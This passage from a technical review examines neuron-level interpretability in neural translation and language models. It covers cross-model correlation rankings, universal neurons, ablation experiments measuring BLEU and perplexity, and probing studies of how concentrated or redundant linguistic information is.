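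Three of the four MaxCorr neurons in the "neither" column have no stated role, but the fourth, neuron 221, appears to be that model's best marker of noun phrases. Its activation is positive on the first word of a noun phrase and negative on the rest, and this activation alone distinguishes the beginning, inside and outside of noun phrases with 79% accuracy. MaxCorr ranks the best noun-phrase neuron among the top 50 of 500 in 12 of the 15 translation models. MinCorr and regression usually rank it much lower.

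The team also looked for neurons that respond to words inside parentheses, quotation marks or brackets. They used labels to find the neuron in each model that best detected such words, then checked where the unsupervised rankings placed it. The F₁ score in the table combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

| Model | F₁ of best neuron | F₁ of second-best | MaxCorr rank | MinCorr rank | Regression rank |
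|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Chinese 2 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 5 | 47 | 37 |
| English–Spanish 2 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 8 | 43 | 21 |
| English–Russian 2 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 10 | 72 | 31 |
| English–Arabic 2 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 4 | 117 | 67 |
| English–Arabic 1 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 119 | 195 | 228 |
| English–French 3 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 140 | 122 | 68 |

In 13 of the 15 translation models, the parenthesis neuron is among the top 37 neurons under MaxCorr. The two exceptions are also the only models in which the second-best parenthesis neuron does almost as well as the best. These two models presumably have to translate parentheses like the others, but they seem to spread the information over several neurons. MaxCorr therefore partly measures how concentrated information is. A low rank can mean that the information is unimportant, or that the model stores it in a way that MaxCorr can't match.

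The rankings also identified a neuron that responds to a pattern few people would have thought to label. The neuron reacts strongly to a number at the beginning of a sentence, but not to a number in the middle or to other words at the beginning. In United Nations documents, where paragraphs often start with a number such as "31.", this pattern marks an item in a list. Linguistic Correlation Analysis could find the neuron only if a researcher had already guessed the pattern.

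Dalvi and colleagues also found position neurons near the top of their cross-model ranking, the same ones that a probe for position had picked out. Other highly ranked neurons responded to conjunctions, determiners and punctuation. To test whether a single model would have been enough, the team ranked one model's neurons by variance and by distance from the mean. Each ranking's top 50 shared less than 10% of its neurons with the cross-model top 50. This overlap of at most four neurons is small, since two random sets of 50 out of 2,000 would share about one. The extra models therefore provide information that these simple statistics lack.

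### Do separately trained transformers share neurons?

These results all come from LSTMs that differed only in their training data, starting weights and target language. In *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*, Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020) compared much more varied models: the recurrent ELMo and several transformers, including BERT, GPT-2 and XLNet. One of their measures finds the best match for each neuron in a layer, as MaxCorr does, and averages these matches over the layer. Others, including SVCCA, compare whole layers.

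Wu and colleagues found that layers resembled other layers of the same model on the neuron-level measure but had little in common with those of other models. Similarity across models was considerable on the whole-layer measures. Agreement between models was highest when each neuron was predicted from a whole layer of another model, the approach behind the regression score. They concluded that different architectures can have similar representations but different individual neurons. An average could obscure a few excellent matches, but the pattern was much the same when they averaged only the best-matched neurons. The models also differed in training data and objective, so architecture alone may not explain the result.

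The result may also depend on which part of a transformer counts as a neuron. Wu's team used the entries of the vectors that pass from layer to layer. In principle, one could rotate such a vector, mixing all its entries, and adjust the surrounding weights so that the model computes nearly the same thing. There is therefore no obvious reason for a feature to line up with a single entry. The units inside a feed-forward layer are different because the network applies a non-linear function to each one separately, so they generally can't be mixed this way without changing what the model computes.

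Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, studied these feed-forward units. They chose conditions that favour matches, with five copies of GPT-2 that had the same architecture and training data and differed only in their random seed. They ran the models on 100 million tokens and found each unit's best match in each of the other four copies. With thousands of candidates, even a unit without a real counterpart will have a best match, so they repeated the search after mixing each comparison layer with a random matrix, which approximates a rotation. A unit's excess correlation is the difference between the two, averaged over the other models *M*:

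$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{m \in M} \left( \max_{j} \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_{j} \bar\rho_{i,j}^{m} \right)$$

Here $\bar\rho$ is the correlation with the mixed units. There is no absolute value, which is reasonable for these models. Unlike in an LSTM, a unit and its sign-flipped copy can't do the same job in GPT-2, because the activation function lets large positive values through and cuts off nearly everything negative.

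Gurnee and colleagues called a unit universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 units passed, about 1.3%. The share was 4.16% in the small GPT-2 and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, another small language model. They acknowledge that no principle determines the threshold, and the choice greatly affects how many units pass. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) analysed five small GPT-2 models at three points in training. At the last point, 11.33% of units passed at a threshold of 0.4, 5.71% at 0.5 and 2.41% at 0.6. Universal units are at least a stable group, since more than 80% of those that were universal at one point remained so later.

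The universal units in GPT-2 resemble the top LSTM neurons. Some, mostly in the earliest layers, respond to position. The most common kind responds to a particular word or part of a word, and others respond to negation, plurals, verb forms, the previous token, or places in Canada or Japan. For 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, Gurnee's team found universal units that respond to the letter itself and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. The choice between MaxCorr and MinCorr would matter less here than in Bau's experiments, because a universal unit's correlation with its best match was on average only 0.105 higher in the most favourable copy than in the least favourable one. In Bau's experiments, the two scores often ranked the same neuron very differently, perhaps because those models had different training data and target languages.

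### Matches across model families and sizes

Few organisations train a large language model several times just to compare the copies, so recent studies match models from different families. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) compared 12 language models from six families, using the vectors that each layer outputs. They chose the best match for each neuron on one set of sentences and measured the pair's correlation on another. Using a second set guards against a weakness of plain MaxCorr, which picks and reports the highest correlation on the same data, making lucky matches look better than they are.

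The average correlation was 0.27 for the models' own neurons and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap was small, but the original neurons had the higher correlation in all 12 pairs of models. For two Pythia models that differed only in their seed, the correlation was higher, at 0.30, but the drop after rotation was about the same. Optimised rotations gave better matches than the original neurons, so de Varda and colleagues call the neurons "partially canonical", meaning neither arbitrary nor ideal.

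This result qualifies the conclusion of Wu's team, since some agreement between individual neurons survives a change of architecture. We can't tell from the average whether all neurons match slightly better than chance or a few match much better. If 4% of neurons beat the rotated baseline by 0.5 and the rest didn't beat it at all, the average gap would be 0.02, almost exactly what de Varda's team measured. The difference matters because a ranking is useful only if some neurons stand out.

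Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, again compared feed-forward units, in models with up to 30 billion parameters. They counted two units as matched if each was the other's best match, and called such units Rosetta neurons. This rule sets no minimum correlation, so the counts are not comparable with the percentages for GPT-2. Untrained networks produced very few matches, with no trend by size. This suggests that matching depends on training and does not arise merely because the networks have the same architecture and read the same text. It does not show whether the model relies on the matched units.

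Matched units seem to become rarer as models grow. Their number increased roughly as *N* raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7, where *N* is the total number of units. The models ranged from about 40,000 units to 2 million, a factor of 50. With an exponent of 0.6, the number of matched units grows about tenfold over that range, so their share of all units falls to about a fifth of what it was. Matched units in larger models also responded to a narrower range of text, and more of them specialised in areas such as code and mathematics.

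Dravid and colleagues offer an explanation based on superposition, in which a network has more features to represent than units, so most units represent a mixture of features. The features that reduce the model's errors most get their own units, and these units are similar in every network. Less important features share units, and each network mixes them differently. If this is right, strongly matched neurons tend to represent important features, as the teams of 2018 assumed. But the theory takes the importance of a feature as given, and nobody has measured it independently for these models.

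### Is rarity a problem for the method?

Gurnee and colleagues take the rarity of universal neurons as evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit of analysis for most of what a network does. They also consider searching for universal neurons an effective way to find interpretable parts of a model without labels. These conclusions are compatible because the search can reliably find interpretable neurons while missing most of what the network does.

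Later but limited evidence supports the claim about interpretability. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) compares each neuron's highest absolute correlation with any neuron in another model to an automatic interpretability score. Neurons with higher correlations tend to score higher in four vision models and, more weakly, in GPT-2, Pythia-70m and TinyLlama. However, the language models received only single words, so the comparison leaves out neurons that depend on context, such as those for position or parentheses.

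The evidence on importance is harder to judge. Nandan and colleagues report that setting GPT-2's universal units to zero changed the model's predictions greatly, while zeroing all the other units changed them very little. Taken literally, this would mean that about 95% of GPT-2's feed-forward units contribute almost nothing to its predictions, which is difficult to believe. Removing universal units also had a far greater effect in the first layer than in any other, so much of the overall effect may come from that layer. A convincing test would remove equal numbers of universal and other units from the same layers.

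The rarity of close matches between models mainly limits how many neurons the top of a cross-model ranking covers. A neuron with close counterparts in several other models, well above a rotated baseline, is a real regularity even though 95% of neurons have no such counterparts. The ranking is therefore enough for a researcher who wants a short list of neurons to examine.

The ranking is less reliable toward the bottom. If only a few percent of neurons have strong matches, most of the others have similar scores, and a low score can have several causes. The neuron may do nothing useful, it may be one of six face detectors where the other network has five, or it may mix features in a way that no other network does. In the two translation models without a clear parenthesis neuron, the best candidates ranked 119th and 140th under MaxCorr, although nothing suggests that parentheses matter less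 to those models. Regression can recover a neuron whose information is spread across neurons in the other model, but not information that is spread out in both models. SVCCA can find that information too, but it doesn't rank neurons.

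## What happens to translation and language modelling when top-ranked neurons are removed?

If the neurons that recur in separately trained networks matter most to the task, removing them should do more harm than removing neurons that don't recur. Both founding teams tested this prediction on translation, and Dalvi's team also tested it on language modelling. In both tasks, removing the neurons at the top of a cross-model ranking did much more harm than removing those at the bottom. It is less clear whether the top neurons are also more important than ordinary ones, because neither team reported the effect of removing neurons at random.

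### The procedure

Bau and colleagues zeroed the top *k* neurons between encoding and decoding and computed BLEU over the test set, repeating this for increasing values of *k*. They did the same with neurons from the bottom of the ranking.

These runs don't retrain the model, so the decoder receives vectors unlike any it received in training. It also uses each source vector twice, once to compute the word's attention weight and once in the weighted average. A drop in BLEU may therefore mean that the decoder attended to the wrong words, or that it attended to the right words but their vectors contained less information.

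Bau's team zeroed neurons only after the encoder had finished, so those neurons had already influenced the others through the recurrent connections. If a neuron for position had helped to compute a neuron for noun phrases, zeroing the position neuron left the noun-phrase neuron unchanged. The test therefore measures only the neuron's direct effect on the decoder, which may be less than its whole contribution.

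Dalvi and colleagues say that they clamped neurons to zero, but not when. Their ranking includes neurons in the encoder's first layer, whose vectors the decoder's attention does not use directly. They presumably clamped the neurons while the encoder was running, since zeroing a first-layer neuron afterwards would have had little or no effect on the translation, whatever the neuron's role.

### The same number of neurons, a different share of the network

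The two experiments used similar networks but ranked different sets of neurons. Bau's BLEU figures in the table come from an English–Spanish model and apply to three of the rankings: MaxCorr, MinCorr and regression.

| | Dalvi and colleagues | Bau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Translation directions | English–French, French–English, German–English | English to Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish |
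| Training text | United Nations documents; for German, data from IWSLT, a spoken-language translation campaign | United Nations documents |
| Models | 3 per direction, each on a third of the data | 3 per target language, plus 3 that copy English |
| Encoder | 2 layers, 500-dimensional states, reads in both directions | 2 layers, 500-dimensional states |
| Neurons ranked | About 2,000 | 500, top layer only |
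| 50 neurons as a share | 2.5% | 10% |
| BLEU lost without the top 50 | 15–20 | 15–20 |
| BLEU lost without the bottom 50 | 0.5 | 2–3 |

For French and English, Dalvi's team started with 2 million sentences, so each model saw about 670,000, compared with 500,000 per model in Bau's experiments. Bau's team plotted MaxCorr results for French and Chinese and reported similar trends for the other languages.

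Removing the top 50 neurons lowered BLEU 30 to 40 times as much as removing the bottom 50 in Dalvi's experiments, but only 5 to 10 times as much in Bau's. This doesn't show that Dalvi's ranking was several times better, because 50 neurons were 2.5% of Dalvi's 2,000-neuron network but 10% of Bau's 500-neuron layer. The bottom 2.5% is likely to contain a higher proportion of useless neurons than the bottom 10%. To remove equal shares, Dalvi's team would have had to zero 200 neurons, or Bau's team only 12 or 13.

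Removing the top 50 neurons lowered BLEU by about the same amount in both experiments, which is more surprising. A ranking with 2,000 candidates can be more selective, and clamping a neuron while the encoder runs would also disturb everything computed from it afterwards. Either could explain why removing a quarter of the share of neurons did as much damage. The absolute losses are also hard to compare because neither team reports the intact systems' BLEU scores alongside them. A 15-point loss would leave a system that started at 20 barely able to translate, but one that started at 45 would still produce usable output.

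### Five directions cost as much as fifty neurons

Bau and colleagues also tested SVCCA, which ranks directions instead of neurons. Erasing the top five directions, 1% of the total, lowered the BLEU score by 15 points, and erasing the top 50 made the system translate poorly. They concluded that the top directions carry very important information.

One can't erase a direction by setting a single number to zero, because every neuron contributes to it. Bau's team instead projected the activations onto the directions they wanted to keep:

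$$E' = E\,C\,(C^\top C)^{-1} C^\top$$

Each row of *E* holds the activations for one word, and the columns of *C* are the directions that remain. Suppose a network has only two neurons, with activations 3 and 1, and the two directions are their sum and their difference. Zeroing the first neuron gives 0 and 1. Erasing the sum changes both activations, to 1 and −1, and preserves only their difference.

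Zeroing a neuron and erasing an SVCCA direction both remove one dimension from the vector, but SVCCA has an advantage. The neuron must be one of 500, while the direction can be any weighted mixture of them. If 100 neurons each carry a small part of the signal for the word "the", zeroing one of them hardly weakens the signal, whereas erasing the right direction removes all of it. Most of the top SVCCA directions identify particular words, and the second one on Bau's list detects "the".

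The result is therefore good evidence that the decoder depends on information spread over many neurons, but it doesn't show that SVCCA is ten times better at ranking than MaxCorr. Erasing five random directions would have shown how much of the damage was due to the choice of directions, but Bau's team doesn't report such a test.

### The language model

Dalvi and colleagues repeated the experiment with their language models, trained on the source side of the same translation data. Perplexity rose much more when they removed neurons from the top of the cross-model ranking than from the bottom. They plotted the results as curves and described only this difference in the text, without giving figures for particular numbers of neurons, so the experiment confirms the direction of the translation result but not its size.

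The size of the damage is hard to compare between translation and language modelling. BLEU can't fall below zero, so its curve has to flatten once a system has lost most of its quality, but perplexity has no upper limit. If ablation raises the average negative log-probability by 1, a perplexity of 20 becomes about 54, and a rise of 2 makes it about 148, so a perplexity curve that rises ever more steeply may reflect a steady loss of information.

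Removing neurons also affects a larger part of the language model than of the translation model. The translation decoder has its own undamaged network and the words it has already produced, so it can often continue a phrase even when the source vectors are poor. The language model has to predict the next word directly from the damaged vectors. Fifty neurons are also probably a larger share of the language model. Dalvi's team gave it similar settings, but it reads in only one direction, which suggests that it has about 1,000 neurons, so 50 would be 5%.

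### Which order does the most damage?

Comparing several rankings on the same model is more informative than comparing the two ends of one ranking. Dalvi and colleagues did this twice, comparing the cross-model order with simple statistics on a German–English model and with the orders from Linguistic Correlation Analysis on an English–French model. Because the models differed, these experiments don't show whether removing the top neurons ranked by variance does more damage than removing the top neurons ranked by parts of speech.

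| Model | Order of removal | Damage to translation |
|---|---|---|
| German–English | Cross-model, from the top | Greatest |
| German–English | Variance, from either end | Less |
| German–English | Distance from the mean, from either end | Less |
| English–French | Cross-model, from the top | Greatest |
| English–French | Semantic labels, from the top | Less |
| English–French | Parts of speech, from the top | Slightly less than semantic labels |
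| English–French | Cross-model, from the bottom | Least |

The German–English result is the best support for the cross-model ranking. Removing the neurons with the best matches in other models damaged translation more than removing the neurons with the highest variance, and the two sets have almost no neurons in common. Removing high-variance neurons should also do harm, because a neuron that varies widely from word to word can pass a lot of information to the decoder.

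Saved versions of a model from a single training run might be enough to rank its neurons, though the final version alone may not be. Bau and colleagues took the last saved version of an English–Spanish model and of an English–Arabic model and computed MaxCorr against earlier versions from the same run. Of the top 50 neurons, 34 in the Spanish model and 33 in the Arabic model were also in the top 50 when the ranking used separately trained models. Two random sets of 50 out of 500 neurons would share about five. Erasing the top neurons again hurt translation more than erasing the bottom ones.

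Using earlier versions of the same model takes much less computation, since most researchers save them during training anyway. But it makes a match harder to interpret, because the versions share their starting weights and a neuron can match its earlier self simply because it stopped changing early. The large overlap suggests that the neurons that settle early in one run are often the ones that reappear in other runs. Neurons that represent an easy and useful feature, such as position, would do both.

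### Neurons for a property and neurons for the task

In the English–French comparison, removing the top neurons from the part-of-speech or semantic-label rankings damaged translation less than removing the top cross-model neurons. This suggests that the neurons most "salient" for a linguistic task, such as telling nouns from verbs, are not always the most "salient" for translation. On their joint conference poster, Dalvi and colleagues give this gap as the motivation for the cross-model method, because the supervised method may miss neurons that are important to the model itself.

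The result doesn't show that part-of-speech neurons are unimportant for translation. Dalvi and colleagues point out that removing them did more damage than removing the neurons at the bottom of the cross-model ranking, though it did less than removing those at the top. Removing random neurons would presumably also do an amount of damage between these two, so the part-of-speech ranking may be better than a random one, no better or even worse.

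The small difference between semantic labels and parts of speech also calls for caution, because it comes from one model, which Dalvi's team describe as only "slightly" more sensitive to the semantic neurons. A translation system may plausibly depend more on whether a word names a place or a decade than on whether it is a noun. But the two sets of labels also differ in number and in how the annotators produced them, which could change the ranking for reasons unrelated to meaning.

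Whether the neurons for a property are also important for the task seems to depend on the property. For word position, the two groups seem to coincide, since the probe and the cross-model ranking picked out the same neurons. Removing neurons in an order based on position labels might therefore have hurt translation more than using either linguistic order, but Dalvi's team didn't include it in the comparison.

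### What a random order would have added

Neither paper reports results for removing neurons in random order. Comparing the removal of top-ranked and bottom-ranked neurons still rules out a worthless ranking, because a ranking unrelated to importance would put equally important neurons at both ends on average. But a large gap between the two can arise in two different ways, as an invented example with 500 neurons shows. Suppose that removing each important neuron lowers BLEU by 0.3 points, removing each unimportant one lowers it by 0.05, and the losses add up.

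| | Top 50 removed | Bottom 50 removed | Random 50 removed (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the top 50 neurons are important | 15 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| All but the bottom 50 neurons are important | 15 | 2.5 | 13.75 |

Both cases agree with the losses that Bau and colleagues report. In the first, the ranking has found a small group of vital neurons. In the second, it has found a small group of idle ones, and its top 50 are no more important than any other working neurons. Only the random order distinguishes between the two. (Real losses can't add up like this for long, since BLEU would soon reach zero.)

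Dalvi and colleagues stress that BLEU drops early when they remove neurons from the top of the ranking. This could mean that these neurons are the most important, but removing neurons in a random order could also produce an early drop followed by a flat stretch, because less BLEU is left to lose after the first few steps.

Other results from the two teams give some indirect, mixed evidence. If almost all neurons were equally important, removing the most variable neurons should have done about as much damage as removing the top cross-model neurons, since neither group is likely to contain many idle ones. In the German–English model, removing the most variable neurons did less damage. This favours the view that the top cross-model neurons are unusually important, at least in that model.

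Removing the neurons ranked highest by MaxCorr, MinCorr or regression did similar damage to translation, but the three methods don't rank the same neurons highest. Bau's team list the top 20 under each score for an English–Spanish model, and only seven neurons are on all three lists. Four of these track position, and three respond to conjunctions or punctuation. Most of the other neurons on the MinCorr list also track position, while the MaxCorr list includes detectors for adjectives, plural nouns, dates and parentheses.

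Perhaps the seven shared neurons cause most of the damage. Removing only those seven would have been a simple test. The sets of 50 neurons removed may also overlap more than the top 20 do. But if different sets do the same damage, many other sets might too, and the obvious test would have been to remove a random set.

Research on word importance in translation shows the value of comparing rankings with a random order. *Towards Understanding Neural Machine Translation with Word Importance* (2019) ranked the words of the source sentence in several ways and measured how much altering the top-ranked words lowered the BLEU score of a Chinese–English transformer. Altering the top five words in the best ranking lowered BLEU by over 4 points more than altering five random words. Rankings by word frequency and by whether a word carries content were only slightly better than random, so without the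 comparison they could easily have been mistaken for useful measures of importance.

Removing top-ranked neurons doesn't always do more damage than removing bottom-ranked ones. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) tested rankings based on linguistic labels by removing neurons from a transformer's layers. In some configurations, removing them from bottom to top was more effective than from top to bottom. The gap between top and bottom in the two founding papers is therefore a finding about cross-model rankings in their LSTMs, and it may not hold for other rankings or networks.

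### Later work on transformer translation models

Transformers have long since replaced LSTMs in machine translation, but no one seems to have published a repeat of the original experiment on a transformer translation model. That would mean training several copies of the model separately, ranking neurons by their correlation across the copies, and measuring BLEU after removing neurons from the top or the bottom of the ranking. Several studies come close in some respects.

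*Rethinking the Value of Transformer Components* (2020) applied the same test to whole components, each containing many neurons. It replaced the output of one component at a time with zeros and scored the component by the resulting drop in BLEU. The score caps the drop at 10% of the original BLEU so that a few very large losses don't dominate the scale. It can therefore separate redundant components from important ones, but it can't rank the most important ones against each other. The experiment also doesn't show which neurons within a component matter.

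Researchers in multilingual translation have ranked neurons, usually to improve the system. *Importance-based Neuron Allocation for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2021) estimated each neuron's importance for each language pair with a Taylor expansion, which uses gradients to approximate how much the model's error would grow without the neuron, so that neurons don't have to be removed one by one. For most neurons, the highest importance for any language pair was about twice the lowest. Many neurons were especially important for translating from Romanian to Italian or from English to Romanian, but very few were for translating from Italian to English. The method then assigns neurons to the language pairs for which they are most important.

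*Neuron Specialization* (2024) used a similar idea. It identified specialised units in the feed-forward layers of a multilingual transformer, then continued training with those layers divided by task. If training with this division improves the system, the division probably reflects real structure in the network. But this evidence differs from ablation because the network can adapt during the extra training.

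*Understanding and Analyzing Model Robustness and Knowledge-Transfer in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2024) also pruned neurons from both ends of a ranking, which it based on how strongly the neurons activated on the test data. It treated "dead" neurons separately, meaning those that never activated or stopped activating after the model was transferred to new data. This would help with an ambiguity in the original experiments, where a few idle neurons at the bottom of the ranking could account for much of the gap between the effects of removing top and bottom neurons.

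The closest later test of a cross-model ranking is Nandan and colleagues' language-modelling experiment, which ablated GPT-2's universal units. Their conclusion that these units matter most held when they moved the threshold for universality from 0.5 to 0.4 or 0.6. But their control group was all the non-universal units, so this experiment has no random control either. Some recent work on large language models does include one. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025), for example, compares switching off 1,000 selected neurons with switching off randomly sampled ones.

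## Is linguistic information held in a few neurons or spread over many?

A ranking of neurons doesn't show how many of them carry a property. Researchers have estimated that number by counting the neurons with the largest probe weights, or by retraining the probe on fewer and fewer neurons until its accuracy drops. Counting suggests that some properties occupy two or three neurons and others dozens. Retraining gives a less clear answer. In a large transformer, a few hundred top-ranked neurons are enough to tag parts of speech about as well as the whole network, but a few hundred random neurons do almost as well.

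### Counting neurons by their weights

Dalvi and colleagues counted the neurons for a label by going down the label's ranking until the neurons made up 25% of its weight mass. In their translation models, nouns, verbs and adjectives each took several dozen neurons. The end-of-sentence mark, question adverbs such as "where" and German postpositions each took fewer than 10, and the names of months took only a couple.

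Nouns and verbs are open classes, which readily take in new words, while determiners, conjunctions and the names of months are closed classes, which have short and fairly fixed lists of members. It is plausible that information about closed classes is concentrated in fewer neurons, because a detector for months has to recognise only 12 words, while there are thousands of nouns and they occur in more varied contexts. This difference may also help explain why position and closed classes dominate the cross-model ranking, as Sajjad and colleagues note, since that ranking favours concentrated information.

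The 25% limit is arbitrary, and a different limit can reverse a comparison between labels. In this invented example, two labels each have a weight mass of 12. Label A has one neuron with a weight of 3 and 90 neurons with weights of 0.1 each, and label B has 20 neurons with weights of 0.6 each.

| Share of weight mass | Neurons for label A | Neurons for label B |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 5 |
| 50% | 31 | 10 |
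| 75% | 61 | 15 |

The neuron count also depends on the penalties, even when the model stays the same. A stronger L1 penalty could remove label A's 90 small weights and leave one neuron at every limit, while a stronger L2 penalty could raise the count.

Dalvi's team used the same penalties for every label, but a fixed penalty restricts the weights for rare labels more, because each of those weights improves the fit on fewer words. This could make months look more concentrated than they are, but it can't explain why determiners, which are very frequent, also take few neurons. In *Discovering Salient Neurons in deep NLP models*, Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad (2023) found that closed classes such as determiners and numbers took as few as 10 neurons in three transformers, and that nouns and verbs took more. They tuned the penalties for each task and counted neurons within the smallest set that kept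 the probe's accuracy. The contrast between open and closed classes therefore holds under a different penalty, counting rule and architecture, even if the neuron counts change.

Related labels also share neurons. Dalvi and colleagues found some neurons common to all forms of adjectives and others reserved for comparatives or superlatives. In French, several neurons for third-person future verbs, singular or plural, corresponded to a single neuron for the broader future-tense tag. The team concluded that the model recognises a hierarchy of properties, but the labels also form a hierarchy. Every third-person future verb is a future verb, so a neuron that responds to the future tense will help with both sets of labels. They also gave examples instead of counts, which makes it hard to judge how much sharing goes beyond chance.

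### A new probe on the top or the bottom neurons

Dalvi's team also trained new probes using only the top 10% or only the bottom 10% of neurons, to test how well a probe can perform with each group.

| Labels | Translation: all neurons | Top 10% | Bottom 10% | Language model: all neurons | Top 10% | Bottom 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English part of speech | 93.5 | 89.1 | 80.6 | 92.9 | 85.8 | 62.4 |
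| English semantic | 90.1 | 85.6 | 73.4 | 86.0 | 78.9 | 67.8 |
| French part of speech | 93.2 | 88.4 | 72.1 | 92.4 | 83.7 | 61.8 |
| German part of speech | 93.6 | 91.4 | 77.1 | 92.3 | 87.2 | 41.7 |

For English parts of speech in the translation model, the bottom tenth of neurons scored only 15.8% with the original probe but 80.6% with a new one. If the information were only in the top neurons, the new probe could do little better than give every word the same tag.

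The two groups share no neurons. The top group's probe is right on 89.1% of words and the other group's on 80.6%, so both are right on at least 69.7%. For those words, each group alone holds enough information to predict the correct tag, so the information is redundant. The top group does better in every row, and Dalvi's team concluded that the information is distributed, but not evenly.

Much of the repeated information may just identify common words. On English parts of speech, the word-list baseline scores 91.6%, higher than both the top and bottom tenths of neurons. In German, the top tenth beats the baseline of 89.3%, but the bottom tenth does not. The test therefore doesn't establish that the network also repeats the information needed to tag a word by its context.

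The gap between the top-ranked and bottom-ranked neurons averages 12.8 points in the translation models and 25.5 in the language models. Dalvi's team speculated that translation models spread information over more neurons, but warned that the architectures also differ, with the translation encoder reading text in both directions and the language model in only one.

Their caution was justified, because the comparison depends on how many neurons are used. With 20% of the neurons, the average gap shrinks to about 7 points for the translation models and 10 for the language models. The same percentage is also a different number of neurons in each model. If the language model has about 1,000 neurons, as its settings suggest, 20% of it is 200 neurons, the same number as 10% of the translation encoder. At 200 neurons each, the translation models have the larger gap, 12.8 points against about 10 for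 the language models.

### How small a set is enough?

Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, applied the method to BERT, XLNet, the recurrent ELMo and a transformer version of ELMo. They trained a probe on all layers together, ranked the neurons, and retrained on the top 1%, then 2%, and so on until accuracy came within a set margin of the full probe's.

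Two of the four tasks, part-of-speech and semantic tagging, mostly concern the word itself. The other two concern syntax. Chunking marks where phrases begin and continue. CCG supertagging gives each word a label for how it combines with its neighbours. For example, "the" combines with a noun on its right to form a noun phrase.

Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, ran the same four tasks on BERT and XLNet with less training text and both penalties fixed at 1e-5. They required the small set to keep at least 97% of the full accuracy. The table gives the size of each small set, out of 9,984 neurons.

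| Task (number of labels) | BERT, within 0.5 points | BERT, within 2 points | BERT, fixed penalty | XLNet, within 0.5 points | XLNet, within 2 points | XLNet, fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (44) | 400 | 250 | 290 | 400 | 250 | 280 |
| Semantic (73) | 400 | 250 | 330 | 400 | 400 | 290 |
| Chunking (22) | 1,000 | 600 | 750 | 1,000 | 600 | 660 |
| CCG (1,272) | 1,500 | 698 | 330 | 1,500 | 734 | 690 |

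Chunking takes more neurons than either word-level task in every column, and also in both versions of ELMo at both thresholds. A likely explanation, which Durrani and colleagues favour, is that the syntactic tasks are more complex. The number of labels can't be the reason, since chunking has the fewest.

CCG's position is less certain. It takes the most neurons at both thresholds in the first study, but with fixed penalties in BERT it takes only as many as semantic tagging and fewer than half as many as chunking. The first study chose penalties by a search that rewarded a wide gap between the top and bottom neurons, and in BERT this search selected an L1 penalty 100 times as strong for parts of speech as for CCG. Some of the difference between parts of speech and CCG may therefore come from the search. CCG also has 1,272 labels, and the best neurons for hundreds of them can enter the ranking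 at the same step, which makes the ranking coarse at the top.

Comparisons between models depend on whether one uses the number or the percentage of neurons. To come within 0.5 points of the accuracy reached with all neurons, part-of-speech tagging needs 368 neurons in ELMo and 400 in BERT, which are 12% of ELMo's neurons and 4% of BERT's. XLNet needs about as many neurons as BERT for a whole task but far fewer for each label. Durrani's team inferred that XLNet's labels share fewer neurons, which could make it easier to isolate the neurons for one property.

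### Random neurons do almost as well

A small set of neurons can suffice for a task even though the model may also keep the information elsewhere. In 2023, Durrani and colleagues also retrained probes on random neurons, a comparison missing from the 2018 tables. They tested BERT, its variant RoBERTa, and XLNet, using 5% of the neurons for parts of speech and 10% for chunking.

| Task and model | All | Top | Random | Bottom |
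|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, BERT | 96.2 | 95.9 | 94.1 | 93.2 |
| Part of speech, XLNet | 96.2 | 96.5 | 95.2 | 91.2 |
| Part of speech, RoBERTa | 96.7 | 96.5 | 94.4 | 93.2 |
| Chunking, BERT | 95.1 | 95.0 | 92.6 | 91.6 |
| Chunking, XLNet | 94.2 | 94.6 | 91.6 | 92.4 |
| Chunking, RoBERTa | 94.7 | 94.8 | 93.1 | 92.1 |

The top neurons beat random ones in every row, and also in semantic tagging, so the ranking finds better neurons. The advantage is 1 to 3 points, which is not trivial at this level of accuracy, since BERT's error rate on parts of speech is 4.1% with the top neurons and 5.9% with random ones. But under a tolerance of 2 points, a random 5% of XLNet's neurons would also be sufficient for part-of-speech tagging. A "minimal" set is therefore one of many sufficient sets of similar size.

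Random neurons give much lower accuracy when the probe isn't retrained on them. Durrani's team took a probe already trained to predict parts of speech from BERT's neurons, kept a random 20% of the neurons, and set the rest to zero. Accuracy fell to 28.5%, while a new probe trained on a random 5% of the neurons reached 94.1%.

In multilingual BERT, the ranking of neurons hardly mattered. On English parts of speech, the top 5% of neurons scored 94.60%, a random 5% scored 94.55%, and both the bottom 5% and the full network scored 94.48%. Durrani's team say that such redundancy makes a model more robust but a single concept harder to isolate and control.

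### Copies, or just more neurons than a probe needs?

Dalvi and colleagues used "redundant" in a broad sense in their 2020 study, covering neurons that duplicate others and neurons that are irrelevant to a task. To look for duplicates without labels, they correlated every pair of neurons over about 44,000 words and defined the distance between two neurons as

$$d(x,y) = 1 - |\rho(x,y)|$$

They merged groups of neurons as long as the average distance between them stayed below a threshold, kept one randomly chosen neuron from each group, and trained probes on the neurons that remained. They reported that a threshold of 0.7 let them remove 85% of BERT's neurons and 92% of XLNet's with no loss of average accuracy.

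The BERT figure averages over eleven tasks, while the XLNet figure, judging by the detailed results, averages over only the four tagging tasks, so the difference between them does not show that XLNet is more redundant. In both models, the reduction is 92% over the four tagging tasks and 85% over all eleven.

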